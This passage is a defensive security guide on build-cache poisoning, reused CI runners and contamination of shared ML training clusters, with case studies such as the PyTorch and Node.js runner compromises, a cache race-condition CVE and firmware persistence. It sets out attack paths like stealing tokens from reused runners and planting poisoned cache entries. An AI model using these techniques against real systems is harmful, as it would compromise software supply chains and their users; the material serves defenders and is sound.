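This arrangement works only if every workflow file is configured correctly. GitHub does not separate cache entries by workflow, so a release job cannot restrict itself to entries from the trusted job. A single workflow left on the default setting can also write to the cache. GitHub's proposal left organisation-wide rules for `cache-mode` to a later phase, so anyone who can edit a workflow on `main` can grant it write access. Reviewing changes to the workflow directory therefore also protects the cache.

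Buildkite lets a platform team set a policy for a group of machines, called a cluster, that controls which jobs can restore cache entries saved by others, based on pipeline, branch and build. A project cannot override that policy by editing its own files. Without a policy, every job in the cluster shares entries by key, including jobs that test pull requests from forks.

### Check that the setting holds

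When a read-only job tries to save, GitHub reports a warning but still marks the run as successful. The example message in *Cache action*, the action's README, contains the words "cache write denied". A maintainer can't tell from the run's final status alone whether the restriction works.

A better test uses a copy of the repository, where a false entry can do no harm. In each job that should be read-only, the maintainer adds a step that tries to save a small file under a new key. The key must be new because GitHub also declines to save over an existing entry, and the maintainer could mistake that for a denied write. The maintainer then looks for the warning in the log and confirms with `gh cache list` that the entry does not exist.

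The trusted writer should run the same test and succeed, because a denied save may have another cause. GitHub also makes the whole cache read-only when a project exceeds its storage budget.

To test the release, the maintainer saves a cache entry containing a harmless marker file under the key that the release would compute, then runs the release with publishing turned off. If the marker appears on the release machine, a step is still restoring the cache. The test should also include a pull request from a fork, because an outsider would try to get in that way, and the project should repeat the test whenever someone changes the workflows.

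Tightening the permissions does not remove files already in the cache. GitHub removes an entry only when nobody has used it for seven days or when the cache is full, so an entry that a job restores every day can stay indefinitely. After the new settings take effect, the project should delete all existing entries and let the trusted writer refill the cache.

### What still gets through

The June change depends only on the event that starts a workflow, not on the code that runs in it. If a maintainer merges a malicious library update, the `push` to `main` starts the tests, which can write to the cache unless someone has set `cache-mode` to `read`. The library could then save an entry under a key that a more privileged job uses. This is the most important remaining gap on GitHub, because each project has to act to close it.

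A hijacked action creates the same problem. In May 2026 attackers took over `actions-cool/issues-helper`, a popular action for handling issues, and moved all its version tags to a malicious commit. According to The Hacker News' *Popular GitHub Action Tags Redirected to Imposter Commit to Steal CI/CD Credentials* (2026), the code read credentials from the memory of the runner's process, and only workflows pinned to a known good commit by its full hash were unaffected. The report does not mention the cache, but code running in the job could also have used its cache access.

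GitHub (2026) made workflow lockfiles generally available on 28 October, so teams can pin actions to exact commits without writing hashes into every workflow. A command-line extension records the commit of each action, including the actions that other actions call, and GitHub then runs those commits even if someone moves a tag. Administrators can require a lockfile, and the trusted writer is the first workflow that should have one. A lockfile generated after a hijack will record the malicious commit, so updates still need review.

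Two other measures reduce the chance that a bad library reaches the writer. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (GitHub, 2026) reports that npm version 12 turns off installation scripts unless a project approves them. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing library updates, now waits until a release is three days old, except for security fixes. The delay helps only if somebody notices the malicious release within those three days.

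GitHub's restrictions apply to GitHub's own cache, and a service that stores entries elsewhere with its own credentials may share them more widely. Depot's *GitHub Actions cache is now scoped by repository* (2025) disclosed that until September 2025 any repository in an organisation, public or private, could read an entry that another had saved under the same key. Depot now lets only the repository that saved an entry read it, and it has deleted older entries that had no recorded repository. Anyone using a third-party cache should ask who can write to it, how widely it shares entries, and whether it enforces GitHub's read-only credentials and `cache-mode`.

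### When a reader can check an entry

Write access matters so much because most build caches give a job no way to check what it reads. Whether a job can check depends on how the cache names its entries.

A content-addressed cache stores data under the hash of that data. A job must already know the hash of the data it wants, usually from a lock file in the reviewed source code. It downloads whatever the cache holds under that hash, computes the hash again and rejects the data if the two differ. To get a false file past this check, an attacker would have to find different data with the same hash, which is infeasible for SHA-256. Anyone may therefore write to such a cache, although they could still fill it with junk. The job must still trust the source of the hash, so an attacker who can change the lock file doesn't need to attack the cache.

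An input-addressed cache stores the result of a computation under a key, a hash of the computation's inputs. If a build step *f* turns inputs *x* into the output *f*(*x*), the key is *H*(*x*). A reader that knows *x* can compute the key but can't use it to check the stored output. The only direct way to check the output is to run the step, which is the work the cache exists to avoid. The reader therefore depends on the writer being honest and on the key covering every input.

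A cache key can easily omit something that affects the build's output. Buildkite's `cache exec` command skips a build step when the files in a list match those of an earlier successful run. In Buildkite's example for Vite, a tool that bundles web pages, the list contains the source files, the lock file and Vite's configuration, but not the Node version or the environment variables. Vite can copy some environment variables into the files it produces, so two jobs with different server addresses in those variables could receive the same output even without an attack.

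GitHub's dependency cache is input-addressed too, since its key contains the hash of the lock file, not the hash of the stored archive. A project can get some protection by choosing what to cache. The `~/.npm` folder in the workflow above holds packages as npm downloaded them, and `npm ci` checks each one against the hash in the lock file before using it. npm doesn't do this check on a cached `node_modules` folder, which holds installed libraries.

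pnpm, another JavaScript package manager, falls in between. It stores each unpacked file under its own hash but relies on an index to record which files make up a package, and an attacker who rewrites the index can substitute other files whose own hashes are correct. Even the npm folder is safe only if the archive contains nothing else, because a restored archive could also overwrite files outside the folder that the workflow named, as Khan showed.

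### Bazel and Nx

Bazel, Google's open-source build tool, uses both kinds of naming in its remote cache. It divides a build into actions, each of which runs one command, for example to compile a single file. For every action it hashes the command line, the declared environment variables and the contents of the declared input files. It looks up this hash in the action cache, which returns a record with the hashes of the output files. It then fetches those files from a separate content store and checks each one against its hash.

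If someone alters a file in the content store, Bazel detects the hash mismatch. But if someone uploads a malicious file and adds a false record to the action cache that points to it, every hash matches and Bazel accepts the file. Restricting write access to the action cache is therefore especially important, and Bazel's developers suggest that a team may want only its continuous-integration system to write to the remote cache.

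The option `--remote_upload_local_results=false` stops an ordinary Bazel client from uploading, but an attacker can run a different client, so the server has to enforce the restriction. A stronger design is a remote execution service that runs each command on its own machines and writes the cache records itself, so build jobs need no write access. This is close to SLSA's option of a cache that only the control plane can write to. Bazel's keys can still be incomplete, because by default it does not track tools outside the project's workspace, such as a compiler in `/usr/bin`.

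Nx builds repositories that contain many JavaScript projects, and it works much like Buildkite's command. It hashes a task's source files, dependencies and settings, and runs the task only if no earlier result is stored under that hash. Teams can share these results through a storage bucket. In June 2025 the flaw known as CREEP ("Cache Race-condition Exploit Enables Poisoning") received the identifier CVE-2025-36852. It is rated critical in the public record, which covers caches for common build systems that keep their entries in such a bucket.

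The flaw arises because the cache keeps the first result stored under a hash. Suppose an attacker opens a pull request with a harmless change and gets malicious code to run in the job that tests it. The job has credentials for the bucket, so that code uploads a malicious result under the hash of the harmless source. After the merge, the release on `main` computes the same hash, finds the entry and uses it instead of building. Encrypting the bucket or storing a checksum with each entry does not help, because the attacker supplies the bad result before either protection applies.

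The record describes a design weakness, not a known attack. According to the record, any contributor who can open a pull request could exploit the flaw, but on GitHub this depends on the setup. An ordinary `pull_request` job from a fork receives no secrets, so an outsider's code would not get the bucket's credentials if the project stores them as a secret. The greater danger comes from contributors with branches in the same repository, and from projects that give the credentials to jobs running outsiders' code. The remedy is to let those jobs read the entries from `main` but write only to a separate area that `main` never reads.

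### Signed caches in Nix

Nix, a package manager that builds software from precise recipes, adds signatures to an input-addressed cache. By default, the path where Nix stores a package includes a hash of its recipe, which covers the source code, the compiler and all other inputs. A user's machine can compute this path without building the package, then check whether a binary cache, a server that holds finished packages, has it.

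The server returns a description of the package with its path, the hash of its contents, its size, the other packages it refers to, and a signature over these details. The user's machine checks the signature against a list of public keys that its administrator has accepted. It then downloads the package and compares its hash with the one in the description. An input-addressed name does not show that the recipe produced these contents, so the key holder vouches for this by signing the description.

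With signatures, users no longer have to trust the server. Someone who breaks into the storage, or runs a mirror of it, can remove packages but cannot substitute others without a signing key that users accept. Source files that a recipe downloads need no signature, since the recipe includes the hash of their contents and Nix checks it.

A package can have a valid signature and still be malicious, for example if the builder's compiler contains hostile code. A team that runs its own Nix cache must therefore decide which job holds the private signing key, and that job becomes the trusted writer. If every build job had the key so that it could share its results, a job testing a pull request could sign a false package that every user's machine would accept.

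## Giving each build a fresh runner

A job can also affect a later one through the machine they share, even without a cache. GitHub replaces its hosted runners after every job, but a self-hosted runner by default runs successive jobs on the same machine. Teams usually choose self-hosted runners for speed, special hardware or access to an internal network, and they have to arrange to replace them themselves.

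### What outlasts the workspace

A job copies the source code into a folder called the workspace. On a reused runner, the checkout action clears this folder before the next job starts, so the job appears to begin from nothing, but the action leaves everything outside the folder unchanged.

In July 2023, Khan got code running on the self-hosted machines that GitHub used to build the images for its hosted runners (Khan, 2023, *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All*). On a Linux machine, he accidentally installed his remote-access program inside the workspace, and the next scheduled build deleted it. Copies he had installed outside the workspace survived. He kept his access to one runner for five days.

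Several kinds of leftover can affect the next job:

- Background processes. GitHub's runner program tries to end them when a job finishes, but a job can evade this clean-up. Elastic's *Tampering with RUNNER_TRACKING_ID in GitHub Actions Runners* is a detection rule for one such trick, which the security company links to Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that spread through npm packages. A surviving process can read the files of later jobs that run under the same user.
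- Changed tools and shell profiles. Besides replacing a tool, as in SLSA's `make` example, a job can add a line to the script that a login shell runs when it starts. Projects that use the conda package manager often run their steps in such a shell.
- Container images and layers. If a job gives its own image the name `node:22`, a later `docker run node:22` on that machine uses the local image without consulting the registry.
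- Package stores in the user's home folder. These work like the dependency caches described earlier, except that no key limits which job reads them.
- Job hooks, scripts that a runner's administrator can set to run before or after every job. A job that can write to the runner's own folder may be able to install one.
- Saved credentials, such as the password file that `docker login` leaves behind. LinuxSecurity adds shell histories and environment variables to the list.

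Jobs that share a machine can contaminate each other without an attacker. If one job installs a newer TypeScript compiler for the whole machine, every later job that relies on the machine's compiler uses the new version, and its results may change even though its source code hasn't.

### PyTorch's runners

The best-documented demonstration involves the machine-learning library PyTorch. John Stawinski and Adnan Khan reported it to Meta on 9 August 2023, and Wiz's *PyTorch GitHub misconfiguration* (2024) dates the public disclosure to 11 January 2024.

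PyTorch required a maintainer's approval only for workflows from people who had never contributed. The two researchers became contributors by correcting a typo in a documentation file, which a maintainer merged. They then opened a draft pull request that rewrote a workflow to run on three of PyTorch's self-hosted machines. GitHub takes the workflow for an ordinary pull request from the proposed change itself, so an outsider can edit the line that selects the runner and choose a machine that the project's own test workflows don't use.

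Their code installed another copy of GitHub's official runner program and connected it to a private organisation of their own. This copy contacted the same servers as the legitimate one, so firewalls would not normally block it. They had administrator rights on at least one machine, where they waited for a job with a more powerful repository token to run. They read the token from the checked-out repository's settings file, then used it to delete the logs of their own runs and add Stawinski's name to the title of a PyTorch release. They could have attached a malicious file to the release instead.

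The token could also start workflows. The researchers put their code in a script on a new branch and started a weekly workflow that called the script, which gave them two access tokens belonging to PyTorch's bots. These tokens gave access to more than 93 repositories. The researchers used a similar method to get Amazon cloud keys with write access to the storage holding PyTorch's releases.

That weekly workflow ran on a fresh GitHub-hosted machine, but this gave no protection because the token stolen from the reused machine let the researchers choose what the fresh one ran. Fresh machines for release jobs are not enough if reused test machines handle tokens that can write to the repository.

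Meta said in October 2023 that it considered the problem mitigated. The researchers disagreed, and in December Meta described its changes in more detail and paid them $5,000 plus 10% for the delay. The researchers had recommended requiring approval for every outside contributor's workflow. PyTorch chose other controls, which Stawinski said he had not studied closely enough to judge. Another researcher, Marcus Young, had already run code on one of PyTorch's machines earlier that year.

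SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks* presents the technique as a threat to any repository with self-hosted runners. The security firm Praetorian found that TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, used a persistent runner to build software for Arm processors.

### Node.js in 2025

PyTorch's weak point was its approval setting, but stricter approval does not necessarily solve the problem. The Node.js project, which maintains a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser, required a maintainer to approve each test run, and Stawinski got past that requirement in March 2025.

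In Praetorian's *Agent of Chaos*, Stawinski reports that after a maintainer approved his harmless change to Node.js, he pushed a new commit with a false, earlier date. The project's tools compared dates to check that nothing had changed since the approval, so they accepted it. Jenkins, the build service that Node.js used for these tests, then ran the new code on its machines. Some of these machines appeared to run several jobs without being replaced, which put the credentials of later jobs at risk. Stawinski stopped there, so he didn't show that he could steal any.

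Node.js (2025) identified 24 compromised machines out of roughly 100. It stopped new test runs on 21 March, the day of the report, removed the machines from service three days later, and was still rebuilding some on 2 April. It also began checking the exact commit instead of comparing dates. The project said its users were not at risk.

Because the machines were reused, the project had to treat every affected one as suspect after Stawinski got in. Reuse wasn't how he got in, since a one-job machine would have run his code too.

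Criminals also leave lasting programs behind. Sysdig describes how the Shai-Hulud worm installed rogue GitHub runners on machines it had compromised in November 2025, much as Stawinski and Khan had done at PyTorch. The malicious version of Trivy, a vulnerability scanner, installed a lasting background service only after confirming that it was on a developer's machine, according to The Hacker News' *Trivy Security Scanner GitHub Actions Breached* (2026). Perhaps its author expected build machines to disappear after one job. If so, reused runners avoided the service only by luck.

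### Ways to supply a one-job machine

The designs below differ mainly in how much they destroy between builds. The start-up times are order-of-magnitude estimates, and actual times vary with image size and provider.

| Design | Destroyed after the job | What can survive | Typical start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral or just-in-time registration alone | The runner's registration with GitHub | The whole machine, including files and processes | Seconds |
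| New container | The container's processes and its own file changes | The host's kernel, stored images, mounted folders | Seconds if the image is already on the host |
| New microVM | The guest's kernel, memory and temporary disk | The host, the base image, any shared disk | Seconds |
| New virtual machine from a pinned image | The guest and the disks deleted with it | The image, separate disks, network storage | Tens of seconds to a few minutes |

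GitHub (2021) introduced ephemeral runners for self-hosted machines. An administrator adds the option `--ephemeral` when registering the runner, and GitHub sends it one job and then removes the registration. The option does not wipe the machine. GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines* leaves that task to the owner's automation. If the automation only registers the same machine again, each job gets a new runner name but still has the files left by earlier jobs.

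A just-in-time runner also takes one job. A program outside the machine requests a configuration for a single runner through GitHub's API and passes it to the machine at launch, so the machine never needs the more general registration token. A malicious job with that token could add the attacker's own machine to the project's pool until the token expired.

GitHub advises against automatically scaling a pool of persistent runners, partly because it can't always guarantee that a machine won't receive a job while it is shutting down. It also recommends sending the runner's logs elsewhere, since destroying the machine also destroys any logs and other evidence left on it. In its 2026 security roadmap, GitHub rejects the idea of runners as disposable black boxes. It plans to monitor processes and files, and to add a firewall outside the virtual machine that would keep working even if an attacker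 controlled everything inside it.

Containers start quickly, but those on the same host share its kernel. Code that exploits a kernel flaw can escape to the host and still be there when the next job's container starts. Manning, in *This Shit Is Hard*, compares containers to a screen door, which keeps out only people who aren't trying to get in. He works for Chainguard, which sells hardened container images and builds software written by thousands of outsiders. A team that builds only its own reviewed code faces less risk, though the libraries it depends on still run in the container.

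A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Chainguard uses Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, but starts separate microVMs inside each group of containers, one for building and one for testing. An attacker has to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host, which is usually harder than escaping a container. A cloud server is normally a virtual machine itself, so it can run microVMs only if it allows virtual machines inside it. When Manning wrote, Google's was the only managed Kubernetes service among Chainguard's providers that allowed this, and only on x86 processors, so the company needed another arrangement for its Arm packages.

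Starting a new virtual machine for each job comes closest to what GitHub provides. For most teams it is also the easiest design to judge, because deleting the machine and its disks leaves little that could carry over to the next job. The main thing left to protect is the image each machine starts from. In 2023, Khan gained access to the repository that defines GitHub's own images. He concluded that he could have merged a change into its main branch, and that the weekly release cycle would probably have put it into production before anyone noticed. He didn't try, and only GitHub knows whether another check would have stopped him. GitHub fixed the weakness and paid him $20,000.

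A team should therefore start its machines from an image identified by an exact version or digest (a hash of the image's contents), and should build that image in a job that outsiders can't influence. A runner normally updates its own software, so a one-job machine would repeat the update at every start. An administrator can turn this off, but GitHub stops sending jobs to a runner that hasn't been updated within 30 days of a new release, so a team that does this needs a new image about once a month.

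Start-up time is seldom a good reason to reuse machines. At 30 jobs a day, a one-minute boot adds 30 minutes of waiting, spread over the day. A warm pool removes most of that wait by keeping a few booted machines idle, and each machine still runs only one job. Reuse is harder to avoid when machines take an hour to reinstall or are few in number, and both are often true of GPU nodes.

### Fresh machines with old storage

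Teams often mount a persistent volume, a disk that outlives the container, to keep downloaded packages or build tools between jobs. Each job then starts in a new container but runs programs that an earlier job could have changed.

Sharing the host's container daemon, the background program that starts containers and stores images, is worse. Teams do this so that a job can build its own images. But a job that can send commands to the daemon can usually start a container with the host's entire disk mounted, and then change anything on the host. Even without an attack, the daemon keeps image layers from earlier jobs. If the text of an `apt-get install` command hasn't changed, the daemon may reuse a layer from weeks ago, and the build gets outdated packages.

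Fluid Attacks' *SLSA compliance*, last updated on 4 November 2026, discloses an exception of this kind. The security company creates a new container for every build step, but on the runners for six named components, builds share a persistent Nix store, the folder that holds finished packages, with earlier builds on the same machine. The company rates itself 4, the top level, for "Ephemeral environment", but 2 for "Isolated" and 2 overall. The alpha version of SLSA, which the company uses, rates the two requirements separately, so a reader who looked only at the first rating would miss the shared store.

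How much the exception matters depends on who can write to the store. If a job can only ask Nix's service to build a package, the service runs that build in a sandbox without access to undeclared files or the network, and the job cannot directly alter what others use. If the job has administrator rights over the mounted store, it can change a package that a later job will use without rebuilding. The command `nix-store --verify --check-contents` detects accidental damage by recomputing the hash of every package and comparing it with Nix's records, but an attacker who could alter the store may have altered the records too.

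A new virtual machine can also contain data from earlier jobs. Some cloud settings keep a machine's disk after the machine is deleted, and a launcher may attach that disk to the next machine. A team that starts machines from a saved snapshot must take the snapshot before any job has run.

### How many jobs one bad job can reach

Suppose a reused runner takes 30 jobs a day and its owner rebuilds it once a week, so it runs *N* = 210 jobs between rebuilds. A bad job at position *k* has 210 − *k* jobs after it. If the bad job is equally likely to be at any position, it exposes an average of (*N* − 1)/2 = 104.5 later jobs. If each runner takes only one job, *N* is 1 and the average is zero, though this counts only influence through the machine.

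Rebuilding every night lowers the average to 14.5, a sevenfold improvement, but an attacker needs to reach only one valuable job. Suppose two of the 30 daily jobs are releases and they fall at random times. With *r* releases between rebuilds, the probability that the bad job comes after all of them, and so misses them, is 1/(*r* + 1). The chance of reaching at least one release is therefore 14/15, or 93%, with weekly rebuilds, and still 2/3, or 67%, with nightly ones.

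Accidents can reasonably be assumed to happen at random times, but an attacker will choose the moment, as Khan did when he opened his pull request shortly before GitHub's nightly build. Building releases on machines that run nothing else helps more than rebuilding machines frequently, provided the test machines never hold a token that can change the repository.

### Checking that a machine is new

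Public logs often reveal when a runner has been reused. Khan looks for the message "Cleaning the repository" in the checkout step, which normally appears only when an earlier job's files are still there. A runner name that appears in more than one job is another sign, since one-job runners usually have random names. Neither sign is conclusive, because a script can give a dirty machine a new name.

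The owner can test directly by having every job leave a marker file outside the workspace and look for one from an earlier job:

```bash
found=0
for dir in "$HOME" /var/tmp "$RUNNER_TOOL_CACHE"; do
  if [ -e "$dir/job-marker" ]; then
    echo "$dir holds a marker from run $(cat "$dir/job-marker")"
    found=1
  fi
  echo "$GITHUB_RUN_ID" > "$dir/job-marker"
done
uptime -s
cat /proc/sys/kernel/random/boot_id
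exit $found
```

The list should also include every mounted volume and package store. One job that finds no marker proves little, because it may have run on a different machine from the job before it. But if a pool has ten reused machines and every job leaves a marker, some job must find one by the eleventh run, so running a few more jobs than there are machines is enough. To test a shared container daemon, a job can create an empty volume with a recognisable name, and later jobs can list the volumes.

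The last two commands in the script print the time when the machine started and a random identifier that Linux creates at each boot. If two jobs on virtual machines print the same identifier, they normally ran on the same machine. Containers show their host's values, so a repeated identifier is expected and doesn't show whether a container was reused. Machines started from the same snapshot can also share an identifier.

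The image digest identifies only the image the machine started from. A matching digest rules out a stale or substituted image, but a container with the right digest can still run on a contaminated host.

An attacker with administrator rights can delete the marker and falsify anything the script prints, so these tests can catch configuration mistakes but not a careful intruder. To detect one, the owner needs records from outside the machine. A cloud provider logs an identifier, a creation time and an image for each virtual machine, and the program that launches runners can record which job it gave to which machine. If two jobs have the same machine identifier, they ran on the same machine, even if the marker test found nothing.

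## Clearing training nodes and shared filesystems between jobs

A team can throw away a build machine after one job because the job usually lasts minutes and only the finished file matters. Training a large model can occupy hundreds of nodes, servers that usually hold several GPUs each, for weeks. The run saves its progress so it can resume after a failure. When it ends, the nodes go to somebody else's job.

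### Where training departs from SLSA's model

SLSA's isolation rule was designed for software builds, and training runs conflict with several of its assumptions. Its guarantees are still a useful checklist, because people will deploy the trained model much as they would install a package.

A software build can start from scratch, but a training run that crashes after several days has to resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights and any other state the run needs. The restarted job therefore depends on files that an earlier job wrote. SLSA's wording allows this because the job explicitly requests the checkpoint, but it does not allow a third job to change the checkpoint in between. On a shared filesystem, only file permissions prevent such a change.

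SLSA allows remote influence on a build only if the provenance records every such interaction. During a long training run, researchers may log in to the nodes to read logs, attach a debugger or change a setting, and they may give coding agents the same access. The checkpoints saved afterwards contain no record of an ordinary SSH session.

Nodes also run many jobs in turn. Many clusters use Slurm, a program that queues jobs and assigns nodes to them. Slurm does not reinstall a node between jobs unless the administrators arrange it.

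A case at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, suggests what a person with ordinary access to a shared cluster can do. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had fired an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with its model training (Fortune, 2024). The intern's methods are less certain. TechNode (2024) wrote that the intern used a vulnerability in Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to inject destructive code. ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* includes testimony from people claiming to be former colleagues. They alleged that the intern spent at least two months altering the cluster's PyTorch source code, killing other people's experiments, changing colleagues' model weights and opening a backdoor through checkpoints. They also said the intern attended the daily troubleshooting meetings and adapted the attack to what colleagues planned to try next. ByteDance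 said that Doubao, its main model, was unaffected. The figure of 8,000 affected GPUs in ChinaTalk's title comes from messages that circulated on WeChat.

### What outlives a job

For each thing a job leaves behind, an administrator needs to know whether using it makes a later job run code. A stale data file can spoil a result, but code in a changed library can do anything the later job's account can do.

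| What stays behind | Does using it run code? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Files in `/tmp` and in `/dev/shm`, a folder held in memory | Only if a job loads a script or library from there | A private copy of both folders for each job |
| The node's scratch disk | Only if a job loads a script or library from there | Erasing the disk |
| Home directories on a network filesystem such as NFS or Lustre | Yes, when a shell or Python starts | A separate account for production runs |
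| A shared Python environment | Yes, at import | A released copy that jobs can only read |
| Container images | Yes | A check of the image's digest |
| Hugging Face's folder of downloaded model code | Yes, if a job loads a model that brings its own code | A private folder for each job and a pinned revision |
| Leftover processes | They are already running | Killing them, or a reboot |
| GPU memory | No, but another program may be able to read it | A GPU reset or a reboot |
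| Firmware, the software built into the hardware | Yes, before the operating system starts | Signature checks and reflashing |
| Checkpoints | Yes, in some formats | A safe format, a recorded hash and a restricted writer |

Compile caches, which keep compiled GPU kernels for later jobs, belong on the same list.

Home directories are easy to overlook because they are not on the node. A changed `~/.bashrc` in a network home directory affects the user's shells on every node in the cluster, whereas a changed shell profile on a reused runner affects only that machine. `pip install --user` also writes to the home directory, so the user's other jobs may import that package instead of the version they expected. A container doesn't prevent this if it mounts the home directory. Setting `PYTHONNOUSERSITE=1` makes Python ignore packages installed this way.

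Some jobs run without a container. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes an Austrian cluster where a command-line job that names no container image runs directly on the host. Its designers consider this acceptable for a semi-trusted research cluster, which is reasonable as long as nobody trains a model there that outsiders will rely on. On Kubernetes, every job runs in a container and the job's temporary volumes are deleted with it, but folders mounted from the host, persistent volumes and downloaded images remain.

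A model's code can be written to disk even when the user refuses to run it. Some models on Hugging Face come with their own Python files, and Hugging Face's Transformers library asks for consent before running them. According to CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), one loading function copied the files into `~/.cache/huggingface/modules` before asking. The library did not run them at that point, but if a cluster reuses the folder, a later load of a trusted model could pick them up. CERT/CC's record, revised on 24 September 2026, lists versions 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 as affected and 5.17.0 as fixed. Upgrading stops new files from being written this way but does not delete the old ones.

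The two hardware entries in the table are partly historical. *LeftoverLocals*, disclosed in January 2024, let one program read memory that another had left on certain Apple, Qualcomm and AMD GPUs. Trail of Bits (2024) measured a leak of about 181 MB per query to a small language model on one AMD card, enough to reconstruct the model's answer. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) showed that the attack worked across container boundaries. It exposed data but gave the attacker no way to change another job, so it matters more for secrecy than for contamination.

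Contamination through firmware is rarer but much worse, because reinstalling the operating system leaves firmware unchanged. Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) warned that a customer could plant code in a rented server's firmware that would still be there for the next customer. In the test behind that warning, which became known as Cloudborne, the security company rented a server from IBM's SoftLayer. It changed one bit in the firmware of the server's management controller (a small computer for administering the server remotely) and added an administrator account. Dark Reading's *'Cloudborne'* describes how the researchers then returned the server and looked for it again. When they got it back, the account was gone but the changed firmware was still there.

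Newer hardware makes firmware tampering harder. For example, NVIDIA's DGX B200 server rejects firmware images without a valid signature. But NVIDIA's security team has shown that an attacker who controls a server's management controller can turn off Secure Boot, the feature meant to stop unapproved software from loading at start-up. Ordinary jobs should therefore not be able to reach that controller.

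### Ranking the risk with a low-water mark

One way to decide what to fix first in this long inventory is to apply the low-water-mark rule from Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model. Under this rule, a job and whatever it writes are only as trustworthy as the least trusted thing the job has read.

To apply the rule, an administrator gives each job a starting grade and lists the stores it reads and writes. A job's grade is the lowest among its own starting grade and the grades of the stores it reads. A store's grade is the lowest grade among the jobs that write to it. The administrator goes through the list repeatedly, lowering grades, until no grade changes.

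An example cluster runs four types of job and has three shared stores. Grade 3 means reviewed code that a trusted team launches, and grade 0 means code from a stranger.

| Job | Starting grade | Python environment | Model-code folder | Checkpoint directory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production training run | 3 | Reads | Reads | Reads and writes |
| Researcher's experiment | 2 | Reads and writes | Reads and writes | Reads and writes |
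| Coding agent's session | 1 | Reads and writes | No access | No access |
| Evaluation of a downloaded model | 0 | No access | Reads and writes | No access |

The evaluation job writes to the model-code folder, so the folder falls to 0. The researcher's experiment reads the folder and falls to 0 too. The experiment also installs packages in the Python environment and saves files in the checkpoint directory, which lowers both to 0. The production run reads the folder, the environment and the directory, so it ends at 0 although it never interacted directly with the evaluation job.

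Making the stores read-only to the production run changes none of these grades. A read-only mount stops production from altering the Python environment and the model-code folder, but production still reads whatever the other jobs wrote there, and it has to be able to write its own checkpoints. The grades improve only if the less trusted jobs also lose write access. In the last column below, only a reviewed release job can write to the Python environment and the model-code folder, and only production can write its checkpoints.

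| Job or store | All jobs keep write access | Read-only for production alone | Only trusted writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production training run | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Researcher's experiment | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Coding agent's session | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Evaluation of a downloaded model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Python environment | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Model-code folder | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Checkpoint directory | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Researchers still need somewhere to install packages, and a private environment for each project gives them that without touching the shared one.

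The same bookkeeping can be used to rank partial fixes. Stopping only the evaluation job from writing to the model-code folder raises production from 0 to 1, with the coding agent as the weakest remaining influence. Also stopping the agent from writing to the Python environment raises production to 2. It returns to 3 only when the researchers' write access ends too. An administrator who can make just one change should start with the evaluation job.

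Applied literally, the rule would disqualify nearly every large model, since training data usually includes text by strangers on the web. It needs an exception for data that the job is meant to read and that a simple parser handles without running any of it. The exception addresses only the risk of running hostile code. Someone can still write data to make the model behave badly, and cleaning nodes won't prevent that.

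The grades also don't account for timing or intent. Grade 0 means that an untrusted job could have changed the store, though usually none has. Most shared stores eventually fall to the lowest grade if left alone, so low grades are useful for comparing fixes but are poor evidence that anything has gone wrong.

### Separating users and temporary files

*HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory keeps users apart on its shared clusters. Slurm gives each node to one user at a time, and users can log in only to nodes where they have a job running. They can't see one another's processes or open their home directories to others. The laboratory also changed the Linux kernel so that ordinary users can't make files in shared folders such as `/tmp` accessible to everyone. Users can share files only through project groups, whose membership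 a named data steward approves.

These controls only protect accounts from each other, so they don't stop a coding agent running under a researcher's own account from altering files that the researcher's next job will read. SLSA calls for isolation between builds of the same project. The equivalent on a cluster requires a separate account for production runs or separate accounts for agents.

Temporary files are simpler to deal with. Slurm has an optional plugin that gives each job its own `/tmp` and `/dev/shm`. *The auto_tmpdir Plugin for Per-job Temporary Directories*, from the University of Delaware, describes a similar plugin. When a job starts, the plugin creates a directory such as `/tmp/job-8451` and mounts it so that only that job sees it as `/tmp`. When the job ends, the plugin removes the mount and deletes the directory.

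By default, Slurm's plugin covers only `/tmp` and `/dev/shm`, which is less than administrators may assume. Arch Linux's *job_container.conf* manual page for Slurm 25.11 shows that `/var/tmp` needs an explicit entry in the `Dirs` setting. Slurm 25.11 calls the plugin `namespace/tmpfs`, while older instructions call it `job_container/tmpfs`. Changing the settings requires restarting Slurm's program on each node, preferably with no jobs running there.

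To test the plugin, SchedMD, which develops Slurm, suggests running `srun ls -al /tmp` and checking that the folder is empty. The marker-file test for reused runners is stronger if it covers every writable folder and both jobs run on the same node.

### Prolog and epilog scripts

Slurm can run a prolog script on each node before a job and an epilog script after it, normally as the root user. An epilog is a natural place to kill leftover processes and delete files:

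```bash
#!/bin/bash
PATH=/usr/sbin:/usr/bin:/sbin:/bin
[ "$SLURM_JOB_UID" -ge 1000 ] || exit 0

pkill -KILL -U "$SLURM_JOB_UID"
sleep 2
if pgrep -U "$SLURM_JOB_UID" > /dev/null; then
  exit 1
fi

find /tmp /var/tmp /dev/shm -ignore_readdir_race -xdev \
  -user "$SLURM_JOB_UID" -delete || exit 1
```

The script kills everything the user is running on the node, so it is suitable only where each job has the node to itself. Its second line is necessary because Slurm runs these scripts without a search path, for security reasons.

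According to SchedMD's *Prolog and Epilog Guide*, if an epilog returns an error, Slurm marks the node as draining and gives it no further jobs. If a script catches an error, prints a message and exits successfully, Slurm returns a dirty node to the pool. The guide also advises keeping prolog and epilog scripts short and not calling Slurm commands from them. The sample prolog in *Node Health Checks*, from the cloud provider Crusoe, does call one to drain the node, although returning an error would be enough.

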